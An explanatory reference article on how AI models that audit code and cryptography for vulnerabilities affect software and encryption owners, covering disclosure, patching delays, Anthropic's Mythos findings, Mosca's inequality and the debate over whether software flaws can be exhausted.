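# Today's software and the AI models that will later search it for flaws

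## Software flaws, patches and AI auditing

Software stays in use for years after release, while the AI models that search code for security flaws improve within months. Code shipped today may therefore still be running when much stronger models search it. Nobody can list the flaws those models will find, but there is evidence on how flaws come to light, how slowly patches spread, and what the models of 2025 and 2026 found in code that experts had already reviewed for decades.

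A vulnerability, or flaw, is a software defect that an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner forbids, such as reveal private files or run the attacker's commands. Most defects, such as a bug that makes a program print the wrong date, can't be used this way.

### The life of a flaw

A flaw begins with a programmer's mistake, which may become dangerous only later. FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to encode and decode video, contained an error dating from 2003. The error was harmless until 2010, when a programmer reorganised the code and turned the error into a vulnerability, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

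The code then ships, often inside many products at once, because developers build on shared libraries. A flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep logs, became public in 2021 and affected about 17,000 Java packages. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) gives that figure and also reports that a Bluetooth toolkit with serious flaws was in use in more than a billion devices and 350 million cars.

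Until a defender finds it, a flaw in shipped software is latent, meaning that nobody who would fix it knows it exists. Attackers get their first chance in this period, because anyone who finds the flaw before the defenders do can attack while no fix exists. Security people call such a flaw a zero-day, though many researchers, including Anthropic's, use the word for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about. In 2023 attackers used a zero-day in MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending sensitive files, to expose personal data held by about 2,000 organisations. Such attacks can go unnoticed for a long time. *SoK*, a review of language models in vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), cites a 2012 measurement by Bilge and Dumitraş in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public.

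Someone looking for a flaw first suspects a weakness and then has to prove that it is real, usually with an input that makes the program misbehave. Building an exploit, which is a working means of using the flaw, can be much harder than spotting the weakness. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the two skills separately. The distinction matters because an attacker needs both, while a defender needs only enough proof to convince whoever maintains the code.

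In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer and waits, by convention about 90 days, before publishing the details. This practice rests on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw during the wait. Older evidence supports the assumption. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. The assumption is weaker when many people run similar models over the same code. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and attackers were trying to use it before the embargo ended.

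The maintainer meanwhile has to triage the report, deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is, and then write, test and release a patch. Li and Paxson found in 2017 that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not fully removed the vulnerability.

A patch usually comes with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The catalogue gained 48,244 entries in 2025 and 89,749 in the first ten months of 2026. Publishing a flaw helps owners fix it but also helps attackers find it. Aas (2026), writing for a project that promotes safer programming languages, warns that attackers can work out what an update repaired even when the maker keeps the source code secret. A flaw that is public and has a fix is called an N-day, and it remains on every system that has not installed the fix. The time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known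 use in an attack. It is negative when the attack came first.

A flaw remains on each machine until the owner installs the patch. In large organisations, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of employees' computers, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite. Repair time runs from when a defender discovers the flaw to when the fix is installed on a given system, so it differs between owners and never ends on a device that receives no updates.

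### How people, fuzzers and language models audit code

An audit is a search of existing code for vulnerabilities. For most of the history of software, people did this by reading the code. A skilled reader understands what the code is meant to do and can see where it fails, but few people have this skill. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, has more than 30 million lines, and only a small number of experts can review how its parts interact when they run at the same time.

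Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, give some idea of the price of finding one. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he counted 81 genuine flaws reported through curl's bounty since 2019, for a little over $90,000 in awards. That is roughly $1,100 a flaw, not counting anyone's working time. Each report, sound or not, took three or four members of a seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours each.

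Fuzzing looks for flaws without anyone having to read the code. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program millions of randomly generated inputs and watches for crashes. It is cheap to run for years, and Google has fuzzed the Linux kernel continuously since 2016. But a fuzzer detects only what goes wrong during a run, and the common kind concentrates on inputs that reach code it has not yet run. Nothing guides it toward a fault that appears only when two distant parts of a program act in a rare order. Bajaj and colleagues describe one such flaw in the Linux kernel that survived from January 2022 to March 2026 despite constant fuzzing and several rounds of human review. They found it by having a language model direct a fuzzer to the relevant code.

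Static analysis examines code without running it. It tends to raise false alarms because it allows for behaviour that can't occur when the program runs. Symbolic execution works out which inputs lead to which parts of a program. It is precise but becomes impractical on large programs.

A language model working as an agent searches for flaws somewhat as a human auditor does, but can repeat the search many more times. It reads the code, proposes a weakness, runs the program to check the proposal and revises it. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. The run that found OpenBSD's most serious flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers caution against relying on that figure because they could not have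 known in advance which run would succeed. These sums also leave out the cost of having people check the reports and write the fixes.

The checking matters because language models also produce convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. Anthropic's researchers looked mainly for errors in how programs use memory, partly because existing tools can verify these automatically. Memory-safe languages rule out a large class of such errors, but much critical software is written in older languages without that protection. A low rate of false alarms on memory errors does not guarantee a low rate on errors in a program's logic, which no comparable tool can verify.

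With all of these methods, nobody knows how many flaws an audit of real software has missed. Lbath and colleagues therefore grade systems by the share of their reports that prove correct, rather than by the share of flaws they find. An audit with no findings is evidence about what that auditor could detect. A better auditor may detect more, which matters for software that stays in use after its last audit.

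### From the AI Cyber Challenge to Claude Mythos Preview

Competition organisers can avoid the problem of the unknown total by planting the flaws themselves. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, according to *SoK*, a study of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past ones, in real open-source programs.

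DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a competition task cost about $152. A maintainer who ran only one of the systems should expect less than these combined totals. Zhang and colleagues found from the teams' code that five teams paired fuzzing with models that searched for flaws directly, while the other two relied on fuzzing to find flaws, so the results were not the work of language models alone.

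Outside the contest, maintainers were receiving much worse reports. Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports to curl were "AI slop", AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. About 5% of the year's reports had identified genuine vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026.

The reports then improved quickly. In early April, Willison (2026) quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, as saying that "the world switched" about a month before and that open-source projects were now receiving real reports made with AI. Later that month, Stenberg described the same change in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them showed signs of AI use, and 15 to 16% proved to be vulnerabilities. Of the rest, a larger share than before pointed to ordinary bugs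 worth fixing. In a poll that Stenberg calls unscientific, people from more than two dozen other projects said they saw the same trend. Reporters seldom told curl which model they had used, so nobody can credit the change to a single product.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest it described had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A flaw in FFmpeg had been exploitable in principle for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Many others were ten or twenty years old.

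A flaw's age is a poor guide to its danger. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the FFmpeg flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Anthropic also sells access to its models, and more than 99% of the findings were still unpatched on the day of the announcement, so outsiders could not verify most of them. The claim has held up fairly well. By May, independent firms had confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. It is less certain how many of the findings were due to a better model. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a clear advance at building exploits but could not say the same of finding flaws, because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time.

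Mythos Preview was the strongest model only until June, when Anthropic released its successor, Claude Mythos 5, which scored modestly better on security tests. Other developers' models were catching up too. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can run without the maker's controls because their parameters are published, match closed models' scores on security tests about eight months later. Any head start defenders get from having a model's auditing ability before attackers do may therefore be shorter than the life of the software they are trying to protect.

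People who accept most of these facts draw four different conclusions. Some argue that owners should plan as if future models will audit the code they run today, much as they might assume that somebody will one day read encrypted messages recorded now. Others hold that a program contains a finite number of flaws, and that defenders with good models can find and fix most of them. A third group expects fixing flaws one at a time to fall behind, and wants developers to remove whole classes of flaw through safer languages and design. A fourth group argues that finding more flaws need not lead to more attacks, since the recorded time from disclosure to attack has not shortened noticeably even as the number of known flaws has doubled.

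## The case for planning as if future models will audit today's code

Many organisations are already replacing encryption that nobody is known to be able to break, because attackers can store what they intercept now and decrypt it if that changes. People who want software owners to plan for future audits are asking for similar foresight. Cryptographers have a simple calculation for deciding when to worry, and with some changes it also works for software.

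### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker who intercepts an encrypted message today can't read it but can keep it until somebody can break the encryption, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". ISC2, a professional association for security workers, notes that storing the data costs an attacker little or nothing. An attacker who has already waited years would probably also accept a decryption that takes a week or two. The NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for codebreaking and for protecting classified networks, said in a December press release that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, but it gave no examples.

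Most planners expect a large quantum computer to be what breaks today's encryption. Much of that encryption, including the widely used RSA method, relies on the fact that ordinary computers can't find the prime factors of very large numbers in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor devised a way for a quantum computer to find them. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that a quantum computer would need 20 million qubits, its basic units of data, to break a 2,048-bit RSA key in about eight hours. Gidney has since cut the estimate to under a million. IBM's Condor processor has only 1,121. Because better mathematics reduced the requirement by a factor of 20 without a change in hardware, the date of the break is hard to predict from hardware progress alone. The intended replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a family of encryption and signature methods designed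 to resist quantum computers.

This matters more to owners whose data stays sensitive for longer. Payment cards generally expire within three to five years, so a thief who decrypts a file of card numbers after ten years has little to sell. A government message may still interest a foreign power after 20 years, and a health record may matter for as long as the patient lives.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the owner needs to migrate to new encryption, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. It is already too late for some data if

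x + y > z

This is because the owner keeps using the old encryption until year y. A message sent on the last day of the migration must stay secret until year x + y, but anyone who recorded it can read it from year z.

Suppose migration takes five years and the encryption is broken after twelve. Card numbers that must stay secret for four years are safe, because even those sent just before migration finishes need protection only until year 9. If data must stay secret for ten years, messages sent between year 2 and year 5 are at risk, and migrating in two years would protect them all. If data must stay secret for 20 years, a faster migration protects only messages not yet sent. Anything an attacker records today will become readable eight years too soon.

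### An exposed time for software

A similar sum shows how long a flaw in deployed software is open to attackers. The formula below is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the literature:

exposed time = max(0, d + r − a)

In this formula, d is the month in which defenders find the flaw, r is the repair time in months, and a is the month in which attackers become able to find it. Both d and a count from the same day, such as the day the software shipped. The fix is in place at month d + r. If that is before month a, the result is zero. Exposure also stops if the owner retires the system before a fix arrives.

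In two hypothetical systems, defenders find a flaw 12 months after release and attackers become able to find it after 18 months. One is an industrial controller, a small computer that runs a machine such as a pump. It takes 27 months to repair because the operator can seldom stop the machine. The other is a web browser that updates itself within a month. In a third case, the controller stays in service for 20 years and no defender ever audits its code.

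| System | d | r | a | Exposed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 12 | 27 | 18 | 21 months |
| Browser | 12 | 1 | 18 | none |
| Controller that nobody audits, retired at month 240 | never | none | 18 | 222 months |

The controller and the browser have the same flaw, found on the same day, and differ only in repair time. In both cases, defenders have a six-month lead over attackers. Exposed time is the repair time minus that lead, so six months is plenty for the browser and far too little for the controller. To avoid any exposure, the controller's defenders would have had to find the flaw nine months before the product shipped, so in practice the maker would have to find and fix it before release.

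Lbath and colleagues estimate that an open-weight model takes about eight months to match a closed one. Even with a lead that long, and with defenders using the closed model on its first day, the controller would still be exposed for 19 months.

That calculation covers a single flaw, and a product may have many. Suppose that a stronger model appears every 12 months, that each one can find another flaw in the controller, and that defenders always have the same six-month lead. The first flaw is open to attackers from month 18 to month 39, and the second from month 30 to month 51. From month 18 onward, the controller always has at least one flaw that attackers can find, even though its owner installs every fix. This assumes that each new model finds something the last one missed, which would need to be tested against evidence.

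The formula can underestimate exposure because it treats a as fixed, when a patch can bring it forward by showing attackers where the flaw was. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, expect AI analysis to make every patch "effectively a public disclosure". If the controller's maker releases the patch at month 15 and the operator installs it at month 39, attackers can find the flaw at month 15 instead of month 18, and the exposure grows from 21 months to 24. The browser, which the table shows as safe, is exposed for the days between the patch's release and its installation.

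The formula may overstate the danger in another respect, because "exposed" means only that a capable attacker could find the flaw. Aitel and Geer distinguish a hazard, which is a flaw in the code, from a risk, which also requires that an attacker can reach the flaw and exploit it. A controller on an isolated network may have 21 months of exposure by the formula but very little risk.

### Why owners should expect a stronger audit

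The strongest version of the argument starts with how easy software is to copy and keep. The source code of open-source projects is public, usually with every past version. Buyers of closed-source products have the compiled program, which they can store and examine later. The maker can ship an update but can't recall the old copies.

A software version also doesn't change after it ships, so its flaws remain for a later auditor to find. An update replaces the version on the owner's machine but may introduce new flaws or make an old error dangerous, as happened with FFmpeg in 2010.

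AI models keep getting better at auditing code. Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2024, and Geer, a veteran security researcher, wrote in June 2025 that AI would "never again be as inexperienced at code security analysis as it is today". That would hold even if progress stopped the next day, but later events support the stronger claim that AI would keep improving. They also wrote that judging whether an attacker could realistically use a flaw "remains firmly beyond current AI capabilities". Less than ten months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which built working exploits. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities without human help in almost every piece of software the company tried. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but Epoch AI's assessment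 supports it on exploits.

Better auditors may also recognise kinds of flaw that nobody looks for today. Aitel and Geer give the example of Spectre, a vulnerability that researchers revealed in 2018. Several pieces of hardware and software, each working correctly, combined in a way that let attackers read private data, so an auditor who checked each piece separately would have found nothing wrong.

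In the SC Media trade column *What ‘Secure Code’ means in the AI world*, Uzair Gadit, who runs a security company, argues that "secure code" describes a moment in time, and that software that looks secure under one generation of tools may need reassessment under the next. Gadit has a commercial interest in repeated assessments, but his reasoning holds regardless.

*Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026) compares the situation with the year 2000 problem, when programs that stored years as two digits risked failing at the turn of the century. Engineers then knew what the defect was and exactly when it would cause trouble. This time, Dash writes, owners don't know which systems have the defect, and "we don't know what date the new millennium starts". The value of a in the formula is therefore unknown. Dash also argues that the year 2000 passed quietly because technical experts around the world had mobilised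 to fix it, and so the lack of disasters is poor evidence that the work was unnecessary.

Dash advises owners to assume that all substantial code now in production is exploitable. This raises useful questions, such as whether a device needs to be online or whether a task needs software at all. It is less helpful as a guide to spending, because an owner who assumes that everything is exploitable still has to decide what to deal with first. The formula suggests starting with systems that have long repair times and many years of service left. Dash's essay also goes beyond its evidence in places. For example, it offers no measurements to support its claim that attackers are finding vulnerabilities in every version of every piece of shared code.

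Government advice has moved in the same direction. *Cyber chief* (2026), a November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses. The two-year figure is a forecast, but repairing the controller in the example would take longer than that.

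This reference organises these writers' arguments around a parallel with recorded ciphertext ("harvest now, decrypt later"). None of them draws that parallel, and it holds only in part. Dash frames the problem as a deadline, and Gadit frames it as an assessment that goes out of date.

### Where the comparison with encryption fails

The largest difference is that a patch can end a running system's exposure, while nothing can recall a recorded message. This is why Mosca's inequality contains x and the software formula has no equivalent term. An encrypted message remains at risk for as long as its contents matter, even after its owner moves to better encryption. A software flaw puts a system at risk only while the system runs the flawed version. An attacker who stores a copy of a 2026 browser and finds a flaw in it in 2030 gains nothing unless somebody still uses that browser. Attackers therefore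 have little need to harvest code in advance.

The difference is smaller than it appears, because a patch closes the way in but does not undo what an attacker has already done, such as stealing files. Dash expects some attackers to break in and wait quietly before using their access, and installing the patch afterwards doesn't remove them.

Software comes closest to recorded ciphertext when it runs on equipment that can't be patched, or can be patched only with great difficulty. The NSA's press release singles out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust. Firmware is the software built into a device. The device checks a digital signature to confirm that an update comes from the maker, and a hardware root of trust is the part of the device on which such checks ultimately rest. The NSA warns that these may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", so that a wrong choice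 at purchase can leave a lasting vulnerability or force the owner to replace the hardware. If the signature method fails, the problem is worse than an ordinary flaw because the owner can no longer be sure that a patch is genuine.

Defenders of software can also run the same audit as the attacker, and run it first. That option is of little use to the sender of an encrypted message, who gains nothing by breaking the encryption early because someone else already has the recording. A software maker who finds a flaw before attackers do can remove it, and usually has the source code and the designers' knowledge to work with. In the formula, d is therefore partly a matter of choice. An owner who fears future audits has good reason to pay for one now, and again when a stronger model appears. Early audits do little for products whose makers have gone out of business or stopped supporting them. Attackers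 can audit those products as easily as any others, but a defender who finds a flaw may have nobody to report it to.

Finally, models that audit code improve in steps, and each step brings some flaws within reach and leaves others hidden, so each flaw has its own value of a. By contrast, once somebody has a quantum computer large enough to break RSA keys of a given length, every message protected by keys of that length becomes readable at about the same time. Gradual progress in auditing gives defenders some warning, since the flaws found by this year's model suggest what next year's may find. It also means that organisations will have to keep auditing their software, whereas a move to post-quantum cryptography is finished once made, at least until somebody finds a weakness in the new methods.

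The right response to "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks is to change the encryption as early as possible, because every month of delay adds to the messages that nobody can protect later. But owners of software that updates quickly can reasonably wait for flaws to come to light and then patch them. The case for preparing for flaws years ahead is strong mainly for equipment with long repair times, where the most important decision is often what to buy.

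### When models audited cryptography itself

In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods. Anthropic distinguishes these from the flaws that Mythos Preview had earlier found in cryptographic libraries, where programmers had implemented sound methods incorrectly. A patch can correct an implementation error, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every correct implementation, and fixing it means replacing the method everywhere.

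The first public case involved HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and nobody had yet deployed it. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its researchers, using Mythos Preview, had found an attack that significantly weakened the scheme. The model halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, according to *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026). Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work, so losing half the bits removes far more than half the protection. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, the trade site PostQuantum.com reported.

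Anthropic announced a second result at the same time, an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. Researchers study reduced versions to see how much security margin the full method has. The new attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it did not threaten the full version that people use.

The proposed scheme HAWK had been through years of expert review, yet an AI model found a serious weakness in it within three days. This supports the view that surviving past audits gives limited protection against future ones. Defenders found the weakness in time, before anyone relied on the scheme, so no users were exposed and the proposal could simply be withdrawn.

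The second case concerns cryptography already in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the methods that secure internet traffic. Each company found weaknesses independently while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they "have always existed". They do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards institute, and the companies say they are not an immediate threat to the public. The statement does not name the algorithms, and both companies are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. Both have moved the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

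The US and British governments had already responded, because the companies had told US officials first. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the NSA (2026) published a joint statement with the White House cyber office and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, saying that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster switch.

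A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said the public should not worry about their bank accounts. The NCSC left its migration timetable unchanged but stressed that the deadlines were not optional. The agency said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

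Outsiders can't check the discovery. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a privacy and security researcher's account of the first days, describes well-known experts trying to work out which algorithms were affected from the wording of official guidance or from private sources. No agency has confirmed any of their guesses. On 3 December, NIST published a short statement expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards, but this seems to refer to separate work that Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind those standards. Outside cryptographers had judged that work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

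The NCSC called the discovery valid, and two competing companies say they found weaknesses separately, so the evidence that something real was found goes beyond the companies' word. Some caution is still warranted, because the companies have an interest in showing how capable their models are, and the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. It is unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, that would be a reason to doubt that others will take long to find them too. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

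The episode makes z in Mosca's inequality harder to estimate. Planners had based z mainly on progress in quantum hardware, which outsiders can partly follow. An AI model that finds a mathematical weakness may shorten z without visible warning, and the public may learn of it only when a government chooses to disclose it. Faster migration reduces y and protects future messages, but it can't protect messages encrypted with the affected methods that somebody has already recorded.

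Moving faster also carries risks. Soghoian fears an upgrade as large as the year 2000 effort but without its years of planning and testing, and warns that a hurried change can take down important systems. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official whom Soghoian cites, calls the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to build the ability to change algorithms into their migration, because cryptography is now developing faster than they are used to. The NSA tells buyers to look for equipment with enough spare memory and processing power to run algorithms that do not exist yet.

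## The case that flaws are finite and can be cleared

Planning for future audits matters most if each new model finds flaws that the last one missed. Some software maintainers expect that to stop. In *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 Mozilla post about the Firefox web browser, Bobby Holley argues that a program like Firefox has a limited number of flaws and that defenders are becoming able to find them all.

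### How cheap discovery could help defenders

Holley writes that browser makers had never expected to remove every flaw. They aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and that even those attackers would use them sparingly to avoid losing them. Firefox, for example, runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with restricted access to the rest of the computer. Attackers therefore try to combine a flaw in the code that displays web pages with another that lets them escape the sandbox.

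Attackers still had the advantage, because people could find flaws that machines could not. Fuzzers tested some parts of Firefox much more thoroughly than others, and searching the rest took scarce experts who could reason through the source code. An attacker could put months of expert work into finding a single flaw, which might be enough, while Mozilla would have needed the same effort for every part of the browser. Once a model can do this reasoning cheaply, a defender can search everywhere, and the attacker's months of work are worth much less.

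Holley bases this on Mozilla's use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release. The team had found no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and the model could not, and no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. Holley therefore doubts that future models will uncover new kinds of flaw that people cannot understand. Developers build Firefox in modules so that people can reason about its correctness, which limits how complicated its flaws can be.

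Any program has a finite amount of code, so its flaws are plausibly finite, but it is harder to show that defenders can find nearly all of them. Holley's evidence compares the model with human experts, which can't reveal a flaw that both have missed. The Spectre vulnerability arose from several components that each worked correctly, so modular design does not rule out flaws between the modules. Mozilla had reasons to be optimistic, since it was working with Anthropic and writing about the security of its own product, but it also had years of reports from leading researchers against which to judge the model.

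Holley cautions in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, software may become too complex for people to understand, and its flaws may grow more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. The argument is therefore strongest for code that people can still understand, and Holley considers it essential to keep browsers and operating systems understandable.

### Which projects can clear their code

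In July 2026, Aas guessed that projects with the means and motivation could remove perhaps "as much as 95%" of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of the year. He reasoned that a program has a finite number of flaws, so fixing one leaves one fewer. Developers could in theory reach zero, though they probably wouldn't know it. They would also struggle to stay there, because any later change, even a security fix, could introduce a flaw.

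Aas offers the 95% figure as a best guess, and it is hard to test because nobody knows X.

Aas expects audits by language models to narrow the gap between well-funded projects and the rest. He writes that Firefox and Google's Chrome browser probably introduced flaws at about the same rate, but that Chrome had far more resources for finding them. Firefox has therefore probably carried more flaws over the years, and cheap audits help it catch up.

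He does not expect every project to benefit this way. Some can't pay for the models or lack developers with time to act on the results. Others can fix their code but can't quickly get updates to their users, or can audit their own code but not the libraries they depend on. Some maintainers have other priorities or object to using language models. Aas thinks attacking such software will become trivial, and that users will identify and abandon it sooner than they used to. That is plausible for a program with good alternatives, but an owner can't easily abandon software built into a machine. Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that much of the older software in connected devices has no dedicated security team and that some of it can't accept patches at all.

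Aas's main remedy is to make audits cheap enough for almost every developer. He also advises projects not to accept new code until models have reviewed it, since clearing the old flaws achieves little if new ones replace them.

### The dispute over sparse and dense flaws

Long before language models could find software flaws, security researchers argued about whether the flaws could run out. Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, asked whether the NSA should disclose the flaws it discovers or keep them for spying. If flaws are sparse, each fix takes a usable flaw away from every attacker. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese agencies will mostly find different ones, so fixing those the Americans find will hardly hinder the Chinese.

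Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others, so two people searching separately would find the same flaw more often than expected by chance. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. He therefore favoured fixing almost everything.

Dan Geer was more confident that the supply of flaws could run out. In 2014, he told the Black Hat security conference that the US government should offer ten times what anyone else would pay for flaws and then publish them (IT World Canada, *U.S. should outspend anyone on bug bounties, Black Hat conference told*). Denning pointed out in *Towards More Secure Software* (2015) that the plan could clear most vulnerabilities only if they were relatively sparse.

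By then researchers had already tried to measure the supply of flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper that became a journal article the next year, Rescorla reasoned that if searching used up the flaws in a program, people should report fewer of them as the program aged. He looked for this decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear sign of it. He then pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs in a way he knew would exaggerate any decline. Even so, it took about two and a half years to find half the flaws, and he could not show that the supply was shrinking.

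Rescorla concluded that publishing flaws might do more harm than good. Let C<sub>pub</sub> be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, C<sub>priv</sub> the cost of secret attacks before it, and p the probability that an attacker would find the flaw independently. Publishing costs C<sub>pub</sub> for certain. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw, in which case it costs both amounts. Publishing therefore reduces the expected harm only if

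p × (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>

If the secret attacks would do half as much damage as the public ones, publishing a fix is worthwhile only if p is above two-thirds. With a huge supply of flaws and few people searching, p would be close to zero, and the effort would be better spent on faster patching and recovery. But when many people can run similar models over the same code, p may be close to one. Publishing a fix is then worthwhile even if the secret attacks would do little damage. Rescorla's conclusion was reasonable given the search methods of 2004, but it does not apply to flaws that a widely available model can find.

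His data was also poor, as he acknowledged. The database he used often failed to record that older versions of a program had a flaw. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), avoided this problem by tracing each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been in the code since the study period began in May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimated that searchers had found 67.6% of the flaws in the original code. But progress was slow, and half of the old flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find.

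Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of data on Firefox. They concluded that both products had become more secure, although developers were not necessarily writing safer code than before.

These results support the view that well-maintained software improves with age, but they depend on what people could find at the time. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, but their count does not include it. They also had no measure of how hard people were searching. A fall in reports may mean that fewer flaws remain, that people have stopped looking, or that the remaining flaws are too hard to find with current methods.

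Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Intensive work can make flaws rare in a particular program, such as Chrome, while programmers worldwide add flawed code faster than anyone can repair it. This fits Aas's distinction between projects that can clear their code and those that can't. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), however, argues that modern deployed software always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

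The danger depends on more than the number of flaws. Geer (2019) cites Dave Aitel's argument that usable vulnerabilities are not scarce, but people who can turn them into weapons are. The shortage of such people protected a lot of flawed software. Models that build working exploits weaken that protection even if the number of flaws stays the same.

### When more searching favours the defender

Whether flaws count as sparse depends partly on how quickly a team can find them. A thousand flaws are too many to clear for a team that can find 20 a year, but not for one that can find 800. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens as both attackers and defenders get better at searching.

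In their model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, and neither number exceeds N. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number of these is

A × (N − D) / N

If both sides always find the same number of flaws in a system that has 1,000, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
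|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 800 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

At first, extra searching helps the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Beyond 500 flaws each, the overlap grows quickly and the attacker's advantage shrinks. The first row resembles Rescorla's view and the last resembles Holley's, so both can be right at different levels of effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the result to organisations that are slow to defend themselves. Such an organisation may face attackers with the latest tools while still searching as little as in the table's top rows.

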